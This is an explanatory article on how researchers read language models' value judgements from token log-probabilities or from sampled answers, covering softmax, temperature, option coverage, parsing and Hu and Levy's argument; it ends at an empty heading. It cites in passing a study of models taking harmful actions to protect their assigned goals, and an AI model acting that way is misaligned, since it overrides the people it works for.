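# Token log-probabilities and generated answers as measures of a language model's value judgements

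## Value questions and the probabilities behind a model's answer

A large language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To study the values a model's answers express, researchers give it survey questions and moral dilemmas, and they can record the result in two ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers before it writes anything (researchers usually store these as logarithms, hence "log-probabilities"). Or they can let the model write its answer and record which option it chooses.

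On value questions, a model's token probabilities and written answers sometimes agree, but the probabilities can also favour one option while the written answers favour another. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot see the probabilities at all.

### A question with no correct answer

A value question asks the model to rank, endorse or reject something on grounds of value, and has no agreed correct answer. Many of the questions researchers use come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies, with a standardized questionnaire and a representative sample in each. The survey instructs its interviewers to explain that there are no right or wrong answers. The questionnaire then opens with "For each of the following, indicate how important it is in your life". The first item is family, and respondents can answer "very important", "rather important",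 "not very important" or "not at all important".

In Canada in 2020, 3,200 of 4,018 respondents (79.6%) chose "very important", 669 chose "rather important", 125 chose "not very important" and 24 chose "not at all important". These are raw case counts, not estimates for the whole population. They come from *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN).

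Putting the same item to a model takes little adaptation. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, took 206 questions from the survey's seventh wave, gave the options letters, and asked each model to reply with the letter of the option that best matched its beliefs. The family question then looks roughly like this:

> Indicate how important family is in your life.
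> A. Very important
> B. Rather important
> C. Not very important
> D. Not at all important
> Answer:

Other studies use other formats. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, the model answers with a digit from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B). In all these formats, one short symbol can express the whole choice.

Shen and colleagues define a model's "value representation" as a probability distribution over the options, which has the same form as the Canadian percentages. But the Canadian 79.6% is a share of people, each of whom gave one answer, while an 80% for a model is a share of the replies that one model could give to one prompt. Variation among those replies may not be the same sort of quantity as disagreement within a country.

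### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. The letter A and the letter A with a space in front of it are usually two separate tokens.

Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. It can be any real number, so it isn't yet a probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the results:

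p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a model continuing "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 5 to all four leaves the percentages unchanged.

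A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. A logprob of 0 means 100%, −0.69 means about 50%, −2.30 about 10% and −4.61 about 1%. Raising *e* to the power of the logprob gives the original probability. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, a model sorts newspaper headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion performing with a symphony orchestra, the model gave the token "Art" a logprob of −0.028, or 97%, and "Sports" −4.28, or 1.4%. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the earlier tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

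Probabilities of this kind are useful for studying choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that research with people can only approximate them, because it has to infer the chance of each choice from how often people make it over repeated trials. With a language model, researchers can read the probability directly, before the model generates an answer.

### From probabilities to text

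To produce text, the software around the model picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the textbook example, that token is "all". With the same model and prompt, greedy decoding always yields the same string. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so over a hundred draws "all" would come up around 44 times and "that" around eight.

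Temperature controls how closely the draw follows the model's own probabilities. The software divides every logit by a number τ before it applies softmax:

p = softmax(u / τ)

At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities do not change. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" in Jurafsky and Martin's example rises from 44% to 59%, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 95%, which is close to greedy decoding. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so at τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities of 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%.

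A count of sampled answers reflects the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, an option that leads narrowly will look like a clear favourite. This distortion matters little for writing a readable email but a great deal for reporting that a model leans 60 to 40 on a moral question.

### How a reply begins

If the first token of the reply is the letter of an option, the probabilities at that position are highly informative about the answer. Whether the reply starts with such a letter depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

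A base model has had only pretraining, the initial training in which it learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. It continues whatever text it receives. If that text ends with a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:", the model is likely to continue with a letter, because a letter usually comes next in text with that format.

Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Jurafsky and Martin describe a preference alignment stage that usually follows, in which people mark the better of two possible continuations and the model is trained to favour it. Nearly every publicly used assistant has had similar training. It makes the model more conversational, which complicates measurement. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, observed that such models may open with "Sure" or decline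 to answer when the topic is sensitive. A refusal may also begin with an ordinary word such as "I" or "As", so the first word alone doesn't identify it as a refusal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reasoning models, most of which are also instruction-tuned, as generating intermediate steps before they give a final answer. The first token of their output therefore belongs to those steps, and the answer letter comes later. By then the probability of "A" depends on the steps the model has written, so a second run with different steps can produce a different probability.

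A researcher can push a model towards answering with a letter, for instance by writing the start of its reply. One of the prompts that Shen and colleagues used ends in "Certainly! I would select option", after which few continuations other than a letter would fit. This makes the probabilities easier to interpret, but it also makes the test differ from ordinary use, where the user doesn't start the assistant's reply.

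### The family question, with numbers

Suppose a researcher asks an instruction-tuned model the family question, reads the logprobs of the four letters at the first position of the reply, and then samples ten full replies at temperature 1. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Logprob | Probability | Renormalised | Sampled replies (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Very important | −1.90 | 15.0% | 29% | 6 |
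| B. Rather important | −1.20 | 30.1% | 59% | 3 |
| C. Not very important | −3.00 | 5.0% | 10% | 0 |
| D. Not at all important | −4.60 | 1.0% | 2% | 0 |
| None of the four | | 48.9% | dropped | 1 |

The four letters together have a probability of 51.1%, which is called the coverage. The other 48.9% is on tokens that aren't option letters, say 25% on "Family" and the rest on openings such as "I" and "As". To get a distribution over the options alone, the researcher renormalises, dividing each letter's probability by 0.511 so that the four shares add up to 100%. (Applying softmax to only the four letters' logits gives the same numbers, because the sum over the whole vocabulary cancels out.) By this measure B is twice as probable as A, and the researcher would report that the model rates family "rather important".

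The sampled replies look different. Five of the ten open with a letter, three with B and two with A, roughly in line with the probabilities. The other five open with a word. Four of these are similar to "Family is very important to most people, so I would choose A", and one declines to answer, saying that an AI has no family. Counted by final answer, six replies choose A, three choose B and one is a refusal. By this count, the model rates family "very important".

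The arithmetic is correct, but renormalising discarded every reply that starts with a word. These are nearly half of all replies, and in this example most of them end in A. If four in five do so in the long run, A's true share of all replies is about 54%, against 30% for B, and the written answers better reflect what a user would see.

However, ten replies is a small sample. If a reply ends in C only when it opens with C, that option has a 5% chance each time and will be missing from ten replies about 60% of the time. The logprob shows the difference between a 5% chance and no chance, which the zero in the table doesn't.

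Greedy decoding would begin the reply with B, the most probable first token at 30.1%, ahead of "Family" at 25%. If the model sticks to that letter, ten greedy replies would all choose B, and a researcher who looked only at those replies would conclude that the model never gives any other answer.

### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives Llama as an example. Researchers can run such a model on their own hardware and read the probability it assigns to every token at every position.

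A closed API is a service that lets people use a model without giving them its weights. The user sends a prompt, and the provider decides whether to return only the generated text or also the logprobs of a few top tokens.

Anyone who can pay can sample answers from either kind of model, but the probabilities aren't always available. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes that many APIs do not expose them. Commercial providers that do return probabilities may give them only for the most probable tokens, as happened with the commercial models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* The researcher then can't see the probability of any option outside that list.

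This matters because the two measurements don't always agree. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions* reports a close match in a set-up where the model's action followed directly from an answer token in nearly every response. But when Wang and colleagues compared first-token probabilities with written answers in six models, the worst, a small Llama 2 chat model from 2023, had mismatches more than 60% of the time. That model is old and weak by current standards, so the figure is better evidence that the gap can be large than that it is large today.

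The problem is clearest when one study covers several models. *Beyond Sycophancy* compares eight, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses first-token logprobs to get the answer distributions for seven of them. Logprobs aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its distribution comes from 20 sampled responses per question, and its percentages are all multiples of five. This is reasonable given what the providers offer, but if Claude's distribution on some dilemma differs from GPT-5.4's, the difference may come partly from the models and partly from the measurement method. A reader can't work out how much comes from each using those two distributions alone.

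## Reading a value distribution from token probabilities

Studies often describe a logprob measure in half a sentence, without reporting several decisions behind it. A researcher has to choose the position at which to read the probabilities, which tokens count as each option, and what to do with the probability of all other tokens. These choices can change which option ranks highest, even for the same model and question.

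### Four ways to score the options

Let p(t | x) be the probability that the model gives to token t straight after the prompt x. Let T(o) be the set of tokens that stand for option o, for instance "A" with and without a space in front. The first-token method adds up these probabilities for each option and then renormalises:

m(o) = Σ p(t | x), over all tokens t in T(o)

q(o) = m(o) / Σ m(o′), over all options o′

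At temperature 1, m(o) is the share of replies that begin with option o. Papers usually report the renormalised q(o). *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses this method on trade-offs between rights, with the tokens "1" to "5" as the options. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) applies it to the words "for" and "against", and takes the larger share as the model's confidence in its vote.

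The method only works if each option starts with a different token. Letters and single digits do, but full answers often share a first token. In the family question, "Not very important" and "Not at all important" both begin with "Not", so the first token's probability can't distinguish them.

A second method restricts the vocabulary. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, test how well models can predict the answers of real survey respondents. That is a different aim from measuring a model's own values, but the techniques are the same. In their restricted version, the model can only output tokens that belong to an option. Software can do this by setting every other logit to minus infinity before it applies softmax:

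q(o) = Σ exp(uₜ) over t in T(o), divided by Σ exp(uₛ) over all option tokens s

As in the family example, this gives the same numbers as renormalising if the researcher can see the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Ahnert and colleagues added it for services that return only the most probable tokens, where an option may be missing from the list. But the options now always add up to 100%, so the researcher can't tell whether the model had put 99% or 1% on them before the restriction.

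The answer-prefix method reads the probabilities after an opening that the researcher has written, such as the one that Shen and colleagues used. Ahnert and colleagues write "My answer is". If r is the prefix, the method replaces p(t | x) in the first two formulas with p(t | x, r). The result shows what the model would choose if it had opened in that way. The model's overall chance of choosing an option is an average over all the openings it might write:

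P(o | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(o | x, r), over all openings r

The prefix method keeps one term of this sum and gives it a weight of 1. This may make little difference for a question about how to spend a free afternoon. But when asked about abortion, an assistant may usually open with a caveat or a refusal, and might almost never open with "My answer is".

The fourth method scores the whole answer. Shen and colleagues take a string such as "A. Strongly agree", with tokens y₁ to yₙ, and compute its perplexity:

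ppl(o) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is low when the model gives each token in the string a high probability. They then take the inverse and renormalise:

q(o) = ppl(o)⁻¹ / Σ ppl(o′)⁻¹, over all options o′

The inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses its logarithm, the mean logprob per token, which ranks the options in the same order. For a one-token answer, the formula gives the first-token result.

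Taking the mean of the token log-probabilities stops long answers from losing just because they are long, since every extra token multiplies the string's probability by a number below one. But the mean no longer gives the probability that the model writes the answer. Suppose a model gives "Very" 30% and then "important" 90%. For the other answer it gives "Not" 20%, "at" 30%, "all" 99% and "important" 95%. Multiplying gives the probabilities that the model writes each string, which are 27% for "Very important" and 5.6% for "Not at all important". Renormalised over the two answers, these become 83% and 17%. The inverse perplexities, which are based on the mean, are 0.52 and 0.49 and renormalise to 52% and 48%, so a clear preference almost disappears.

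Something similar happens when the string includes the letter. Once the model has written "A", the rest of "A. Very important" is nearly certain, because the prompt has just listed it. If the answer has four tokens and only the letter is in doubt, the score is the fourth root of the letter's probability. A model that puts 90% on A and 10% on B then comes out at 63% and 37%. This is equivalent to raising the temperature to 4. The options keep their order if they all have the same number of tokens, but the percentages no longer show how often the model would choose each one. A flatter distribution also tends to change less when someone rewords the prompt, which may partly explain why Shen and colleagues found this score the most stable.

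*Measuring the Machine* (2026) also scores whole answers to World Values Survey items. It turns the likelihoods of a fixed set of answer phrases into a distribution and averages it over several paraphrases of the question. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording, but it doesn't correct a scoring rule that flattens the distribution for every wording.

### Which tokens count as an answer

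Some models put most of their probability on "A" with a leading space, and others on "A" without one. Shen and colleagues found that Bloomz, an open model with 7 billion parameters, favours the spaced version. For such models, switching between the two sets of tokens could change the chosen option on more than half of the questions. Two people guessing at random among four options would disagree on 75% of them. A researcher who reads the wrong set is comparing only the small remaining probabilities, and their order may have little to do with the order of the main ones. Shen and colleagues counted both versions in their other experiments.

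Adding up the probabilities of each option's spellings can change which option ranks first, even when every spelling is plausible. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which one option has two spellings with a probability of 0.25 each, and another has a single spelling with a probability of 0.40. The first option has the higher total, 0.50, but greedy decoding would produce the second. The totals better reflect how often each option would come up in sampling.

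A researcher can also count too many tokens towards a label. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that match a label after removing spaces and ignoring case. In Llama 3.1 8B, that makes seven tokens for A and eight for B. The rule includes unusual spellings, but it also counts the lowercase "a", which is an English word. If a researcher used this rule with the prefix "My answer is", any probability the model gave to "a" as the start of "a cautious yes" would count towards option A. B and C don't have this problem, so the error would always favour A.

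In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models rate statements from 1 to 6. The base models write a space as a separate token before the digit, so most of the probability at the first position would have gone to the space. The researchers therefore ended the prompt with the space and read the probabilities at the next position.

Larger numbers can take several tokens. The World Values Survey has respondents rate acts such as avoiding a fare on public transport from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Many models write 10 as "1" followed by "0". Suppose such a model starts its answer with "1" 40% of the time and then adds a "0" in three out of four of those cases. Then 30% of its answers are 10 and 10% are 1, but the first token's probabilities alone would put all 40% at 1.

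Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, deal with this by multiplying conditional probabilities. One of their games asks how much a player takes from a shared resource, from 0 to 30 units. For a model that writes digits separately, the chance of 23 is

P("23") = P(first digit is 2) · P(second digit is 3 | first digit is 2)

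A strict rule counts a reply as 2 only if the next token ends the output, so that 2 doesn't absorb the probability of 20 or 23. *Language-model ratings of depression* requires only that the next token not be another digit, so it also counts replies such as "2, because others need it too". The difference can be large. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, reports a case in which "3" had a probability of 0.797 as the first digit. The model almost never stopped after the number, so complete answers, meaning a number followed by the end of the output, had a total probability of less than 0.00005.

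The multiplication also requires the probability of the second digit given the first. If an API has generated "18", its logprobs at the second position apply only to numbers that begin with 1, so they can't be used for 23. With an open-weight model, a researcher can supply each first digit in turn and read the probabilities for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) does this for estimates from 0 to 100, leaving out any first digit with less than a ten-thousandth of the probability and any continuation that turns into a decimal, a sum or further text.

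### How much probability the options hold

The coverage C is the sum of m(o) over all options before renormalising. Papers also call it option mass, answer mass or valid mass. It was 51.1% in the invented family example, but it can be much lower.

Suppose a researcher asks an instruction-tuned model whether the government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas. The model gives 55% to "I", 20% to "This", 17% to other words and the remaining 8% to the four letters combined. These figures are invented too.

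| Option | Probability | Renormalised | Possible share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Definitely should | 0.3% | 4% | 0.3–92.3% |
| B. Probably should | 7.2% | 90% | 7.2–99.2% |
| C. Probably should not | 0.4% | 5% | 0.4–92.4% |
| D. Definitely should not | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1–92.1% |

After renormalising, the answer that the government probably should have this right gets 90% of the probability. But that figure describes only the 8% of replies that open with a letter. The last column gives the range for each option's true share of all replies, assuming that a reply which opens with a letter sticks to it. The share is m(o) if none of the other replies choose the option, and m(o) + 1 − C if all of them do. For B, the range is so wide that we learn almost nothing about its true share.

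In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters was supposed to give a number, but its most probable first tokens were "Sure" at 41%, "Let" at 19% and "I" at 7%. The study excludes any result with coverage below 0.0001, because the renormalised figures then reflect rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

Other cut-offs are much higher. Montero-Porras and colleagues flag any result with coverage below 0.90 and leave it out of analyses that need the full distribution. *Same Answer, Different Future* studies how models learn from sequences of H's and T's. To choose a prompt format for each model, it requires a median coverage of at least 0.30 and applies two tests of whether the predictions respond to evidence. Because the threshold applies to the median, up to half of the individual readings can fall below it.

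The reasoning in the table also shows what each cut-off guarantees. The unread replies can overturn the leading option if their share, 1 − C, is larger than the gap between the top two options before renormalising. At a coverage of 0.90, a lead of more than about 11 percentage points after renormalising is safe. At 0.30, no lead is safe, because even if one option has the entire 30%, the other 70% could go to another. Coverage has to exceed one half before any result is certain. The unread replies may well divide in the same way as the others, but the first-token probabilities can't establish that. A cut-off of 0.30 is reasonable for discarding a prompt format that doesn't work, but it is too low to support a claim about which side of a moral question a model would take.

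A strict cut-off can also skew the results. Montero-Porras and colleagues see only the five most probable tokens at each position, in a game with 31 possible answers. A model that spreads its probability over many amounts can fall below 0.90 even if every reply is a valid number. The remaining results will come disproportionately from models with concentrated distributions. This could be serious for a study of values, since it would remove the questions on which a model's probability is most spread out across the answers.

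Some studies set a lower minimum for coverage. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* excludes single ratings with coverage below 0.20, a rule set in advance. This removed between 23 and 40 of 1,260 ratings per run in the first experiment. *Population Fidelity* (2026) flags a whole run if its mean coverage is below 0.10, and none of its reported runs fell that low. Both rules catch outright failures, but they still allow results such as 25% coverage, which leaves three quarters of the replies unknown.

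Researchers can also check whether the single most probable token is an option. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) compared this check with a coverage threshold of one half on 1,024 readings, and the results differed on only 13. In the surveillance example, the check would flag the reading because "I" is far more probable than "B". It would miss the problem if the 92% were spread over dozens of words with less than 7% each, because "B" would then be the most probable token.

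A high percentage in a methods section may also describe only part of the model's probability. *Beyond Sycophancy* reports that, for two models whose providers return only five tokens, those tokens covered more than 99% of the probability on digits. A model with only 8% of its total probability on digits could reach the same figure, so this result doesn't show that the models were likely to answer with a digit. The ratio in *Uncovering Political Bias* has a similar problem. The paper finds values near 1.0 for GPT models and suggests that they "adopt strong and stable ideological commitments". But a ratio of 0.99 between "for" and "against" is possible whether the two words hold nearly all of the model's probability or a tiny part of it, so supporting the claim also requires reporting their total probability.

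### Hu and Levy's argument

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the main argument against relying on a model's generated answers, even though these may seem easier to use given the many ways that reading probabilities can go wrong. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* cites them as a precedent for reading decisions from probabilities. Their argument, which is about language, runs roughly as follows.

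1. The basic thing a language model computes is the probability of a token given the text before it. A researcher with access to the output layer can read this directly.
2. These probabilities imply a probability for any string of words, which reflects what the model has learned about the language.
3. A question about language tests two abilities together: whether the model has learned a pattern, and whether it can report on that pattern when asked.
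4. Nothing guarantees that the report matches the probabilities.
5. So if a model answers a question about grammar wrongly, it may still have learned the rule.

Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a direct test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. A prompted test quotes the same words in a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same distribution in both tests.

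Hu and Levy ran such comparisons on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to choose the more plausible ending ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The direct method nearly always did best. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words better when given an instruction. The two measurements also became less correlated as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

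Hu and Levy tested older models, none of them chat models, and their prompts contained no worked examples, though examples might have helped. They acknowledge these limits and don't claim that prompting is always worse. Their experiments include enough clear cases to support the narrower conclusion that a wrong answer to a question doesn't prove the model lacks the knowledge.

### From grammar to values

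In this argument, direct measurement has three main advantages: it is graded, it is exact, and it doesn't depend on the model's skill at answering questions about itself. These advantages don't apply equally well to measuring values.

Token probabilities can show differences that a single written answer hides. Two models may both choose "rather important", one with 51% probability and the other with 99%. On a numbered scale, researchers often reduce the distribution to a mean rating, R = Σ k · q(k), as *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* does. The mean keeps fractions of a point but loses the shape of the distribution. For example, a model split evenly between 1 and 6 gets 3.5, as does one split evenly between 3 and 4.

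*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) uses log-odds to measure moral judgements. It adds up the probabilities of "acceptable" and "yes", with and without capitals, does the same for "unacceptable" and "no", and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. In 59% of its examples, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1. A rise from 1% to 2% is much easier to see in log-odds than in probabilities, which helps researchers detect small effects inside a model, though a user would rarely notice such a change in the answers.

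A value distribution read from token probabilities has no sampling error when the prompt and the set of tokens are fixed. It is exact only for that wording, so *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions* averages over several templates and reversed option orders. Software can also cause problems. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, some small Gemma models returned no valid probabilities on Apple's graphics software but worked on Nvidia's. The researchers did not find out why.

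The advantage that matters most to Hu and Levy is independence from self-report, which the usual value measurement lacks. Their prompted tests of grammar also read probabilities. They asked whether a sentence was good English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or showed two sentences and compared "1" and "2". A survey question followed by the probabilities of A, B, C and D has the same form, since it asks the model for a judgement and reads the answer from the first token's probabilities. Under Hu and Levy's division this is prompting, so their results aren't evidence that first-token probabilities reveal a model's values better than its written answers do.

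A direct measure of values would need a string whose probability is the quantity we want to measure. For subject-verb agreement, the choice of string is fairly obvious, although even there probability is not the same as grammaticality, since a grammatical sentence can be very unlikely. For values, it is hard to find such a string. The difference in probability between "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is fine" might reflect what appears in print more than what the model would endorse. A model trained to predict text gives a high probability to sentences people often write, including ones they reject, quote or put in the mouth of a character, and people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted.

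Scoring evaluative words comes closer. If a prompt breaks off after "Breaking this promise would be", the model only has to continue the sentence. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) adds up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", "justified" and "fine", and subtracts those of 14 disapproving ones. This avoids option letters, but the score still depends on which words are listed, and an earlier version had ten on each side. The words were also chosen partly for convenience, since each had to be a single token in three model families. The study analyses a pair of scenarios only if the score is at least 0.02 higher for the permissive version. This makes sense for locating the parts of a model that produce a moral judgement, but the selected pairs can't then be used as evidence that the score measures values correctly.

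Hu and Levy could say that direct measurement was better because it got more answers right. Value questions have no right answer, so a difference between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Part of their conclusion still applies to value questions. If an assistant replies that it has no opinion on euthanasia, this doesn't prove that its probabilities are balanced, just as a wrong answer about grammar doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the rule. Whether a lean in those probabilities counts as a value is a separate question.

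Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a reason for caution about that further question. He compared six open-weight base models with versions post-trained to act as assistants. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that look for the same distinction in a model's internal activity. The probes separated the texts well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, post-training made these answers worse. It improved the answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. On that task, the probes separated true from false statements with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers until they were post-trained.

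The strength of the answers changed too. When the prompt stated how common AI texts were, base models shifted their log-odds by less than the stated rate warranted, and most post-trained models shifted theirs by more. This weakens the case for gradedness, because the difference between a 90% from one model and a 70% from another may partly reflect how strongly training makes each model answer. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled examples to the training data, which moved the answers towards the labels but hardly changed what the probes found in the text itself.

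Laubrock studied authorship and truth, where he could check the answers, and his results may not transfer directly to moral questions. But an answer token's probability comes at the end of the same process, and training can change that process without changing what the model has picked up from the text. If post-training raises the probability of "very important" on the family question from 40% to 90%, we can't tell from those two numbers whether the model now represents family differently or only answers differently.

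## Reading a value judgement from generated answers

Generated answers take in the whole reply, including everything after the first token. The model writes a reply y, and a parser then assigns that reply to an option. The parser can be a line of code, another language model or a person. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define the resulting distribution as

π(o) = Σ P(y), over all replies y with φ(y) = o

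P(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and φ is the parser. The parser assigns any reply that states no valid outcome to an extra outcome, ⊥, so the probabilities still sum to one. If the parser reads every reply correctly, π is the model's answer distribution. A model has too many possible replies to list, so researchers estimate π from a sample. The methods differ in what they let the model write, and therefore in which distribution the sample estimates.

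### From a fixed format to free text

Forced choice in a fixed format leaves the model the least freedom. Ahnert and colleagues have the model fill in a form with one field, "answer_option", and restrict its vocabulary to the listed options, so it can't refuse. If the options start with different tokens, sampling from this form at temperature 1 estimates the same quantity as the answer-prefix method, with the opening of the form as the prefix. The output looks like an ordinary answer, but it doesn't show the coverage, and neither does their restricted first-token method.

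A milder version only specifies the answer format. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) has models rate short scenarios that people also rated, tells them to respond with only the number, and extracts any valid number from the reply. Models can still refuse, and instruction-tuned models did in a few replies, for instance by stating that they can't make a hiring decision. Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, gave invalid replies much more often, so an invalid reply from one may have nothing to do with the topic.

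The share of forced choices that fall on one side is easy to misread. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and scores a model by how often it takes a given side, such as the secular side of a sacred–secular scale. Each scenario is run at least 30 times at temperature 0, where the answers hardly vary. A score of 70% therefore means that the model took the secular side in about 70% of the scenarios, not that it would take that side 70% of the time in any one of them. Because the repeated answers are so similar, the researchers treat each scenario as one observation instead of counting all of the runs, which number at least 6,750.

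The model can also write out its reasoning before it chooses. Ahnert and colleagues do this by adding a "reasoning" field before the answer field. Repeated sampling then estimates how often the model chooses each option, averaged over all the reasoning it might write. The instruction to reason changes the prompt, so the result may differ from the answer a user gets by simply asking. When Ahnert and colleagues predicted the answers of real survey respondents, reasoning first gave slightly worse predictions than choosing at once on three sets of election data, but better ones on questions about social and cultural change. These results can't settle which method better reflects the model's own value judgements, because the aim was to imitate other people.

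With free text, the model writes an ordinary reply and the parser has to interpret it. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* asks models for a paragraph about a scenario in which a government limits a right. It samples five replies per scenario and uses GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge to rate each one from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The method estimates how often a model writes replies that this judge would give each rating, so another judge could produce a different distribution from the same replies. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which tends to exaggerate any lead one rating has over the others.

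### Percentages that the model writes itself

In a verbalized distribution, the model writes a percentage for each option, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%", instead of choosing one. One reply gives a full distribution, which is convenient when an API doesn't return token probabilities. But the model generates the percentages as text, so they may not match how often it would choose each option.

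Arabi and colleagues show that a model's choices can differ widely from the percentages it states. They told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. The error was in sampling rather than in reading the prompt, since the model could correctly state the type and parameters of at least 90% of the target distributions in five common families. Larger models without special training did no better at sampling. Value questions don't supply a distribution to follow, as these prompts did, so there is even less reason to expect a model's stated percentages to match its choices.

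The results in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) seem to support using verbalized distributions. The paper tested how well models could reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. It scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On average, GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.229 away from the real groups' answers, and its token probabilities were 0.550 away. The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363.

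However, the target in that test was public opinion. A model that states a well-spread distribution but picks the same option nearly every time may be describing the public accurately and its own behaviour wrongly. Depending on the prompt, a model that writes 70% next to "very important" could be estimating how people answer, forecasting its own replies or rating how strongly it favours the option. A researcher who wants the forecast has to ask for it explicitly and can only check it by sampling answers.

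### From a reply to a choice

Wang and colleagues measured how well different parsers recover a choice from text. They took 414 questions from American opinion surveys, collected replies from five models, and had one person label all 2,070 replies and another review the labels. The table gives the share of replies that each parser labelled correctly.

| Parser | Average | Range across the five models |
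|---|---|---|
| String matching | 55% | 25–72% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% | 22–57% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples | 72% | 64–82% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% | 96–100% |

The string matching looked for a capital letter followed by a full stop. This finds the choice in "C. Above average" but fails on a refusal that names no option. It did worst on the smallest Llama 2 model, which also had the highest refusal rate. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) solved most of the problem, and even 80 examples were enough to reach about 97%.

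The 99% accuracy applies to replies from the same five models to the same survey. A newer model with a different style may need new labels. Some replies have no single right label. For example, one model's reply to a question about how other countries view the United States under Joe Biden included both "a little more positively" and "a lot more positively". Wang and colleagues counted the classifier as correct if it picked either.

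Extracting a named option is fairly easy, but judging how strongly a paragraph supports something is harder. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, two machine learning students rated 100 replies on the five-point scale. Their ratings were identical for 56% of the replies and within one point for 95%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.43, usually considered moderate. The GPT-4.1 judge matched one student exactly on 80% of the replies and came within one point on 97%. For the other student, the figures were 62% and 98%.

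The judge agreed with each student more often than the students agreed with each other, so replacing it with either of them wouldn't clearly improve the labels. But the students' disagreement also limits what "correct" can mean here. Their exact agreement fell to 18% on the replies from GPT-4o, though that is two of only 11 replies. One-point errors hardly affect an average over hundreds of replies if they go in both directions, but they matter a lot for a claim about a single scenario, where one point can separate a conditional rejection from a neutral answer.

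### Counting refusals and invalid replies

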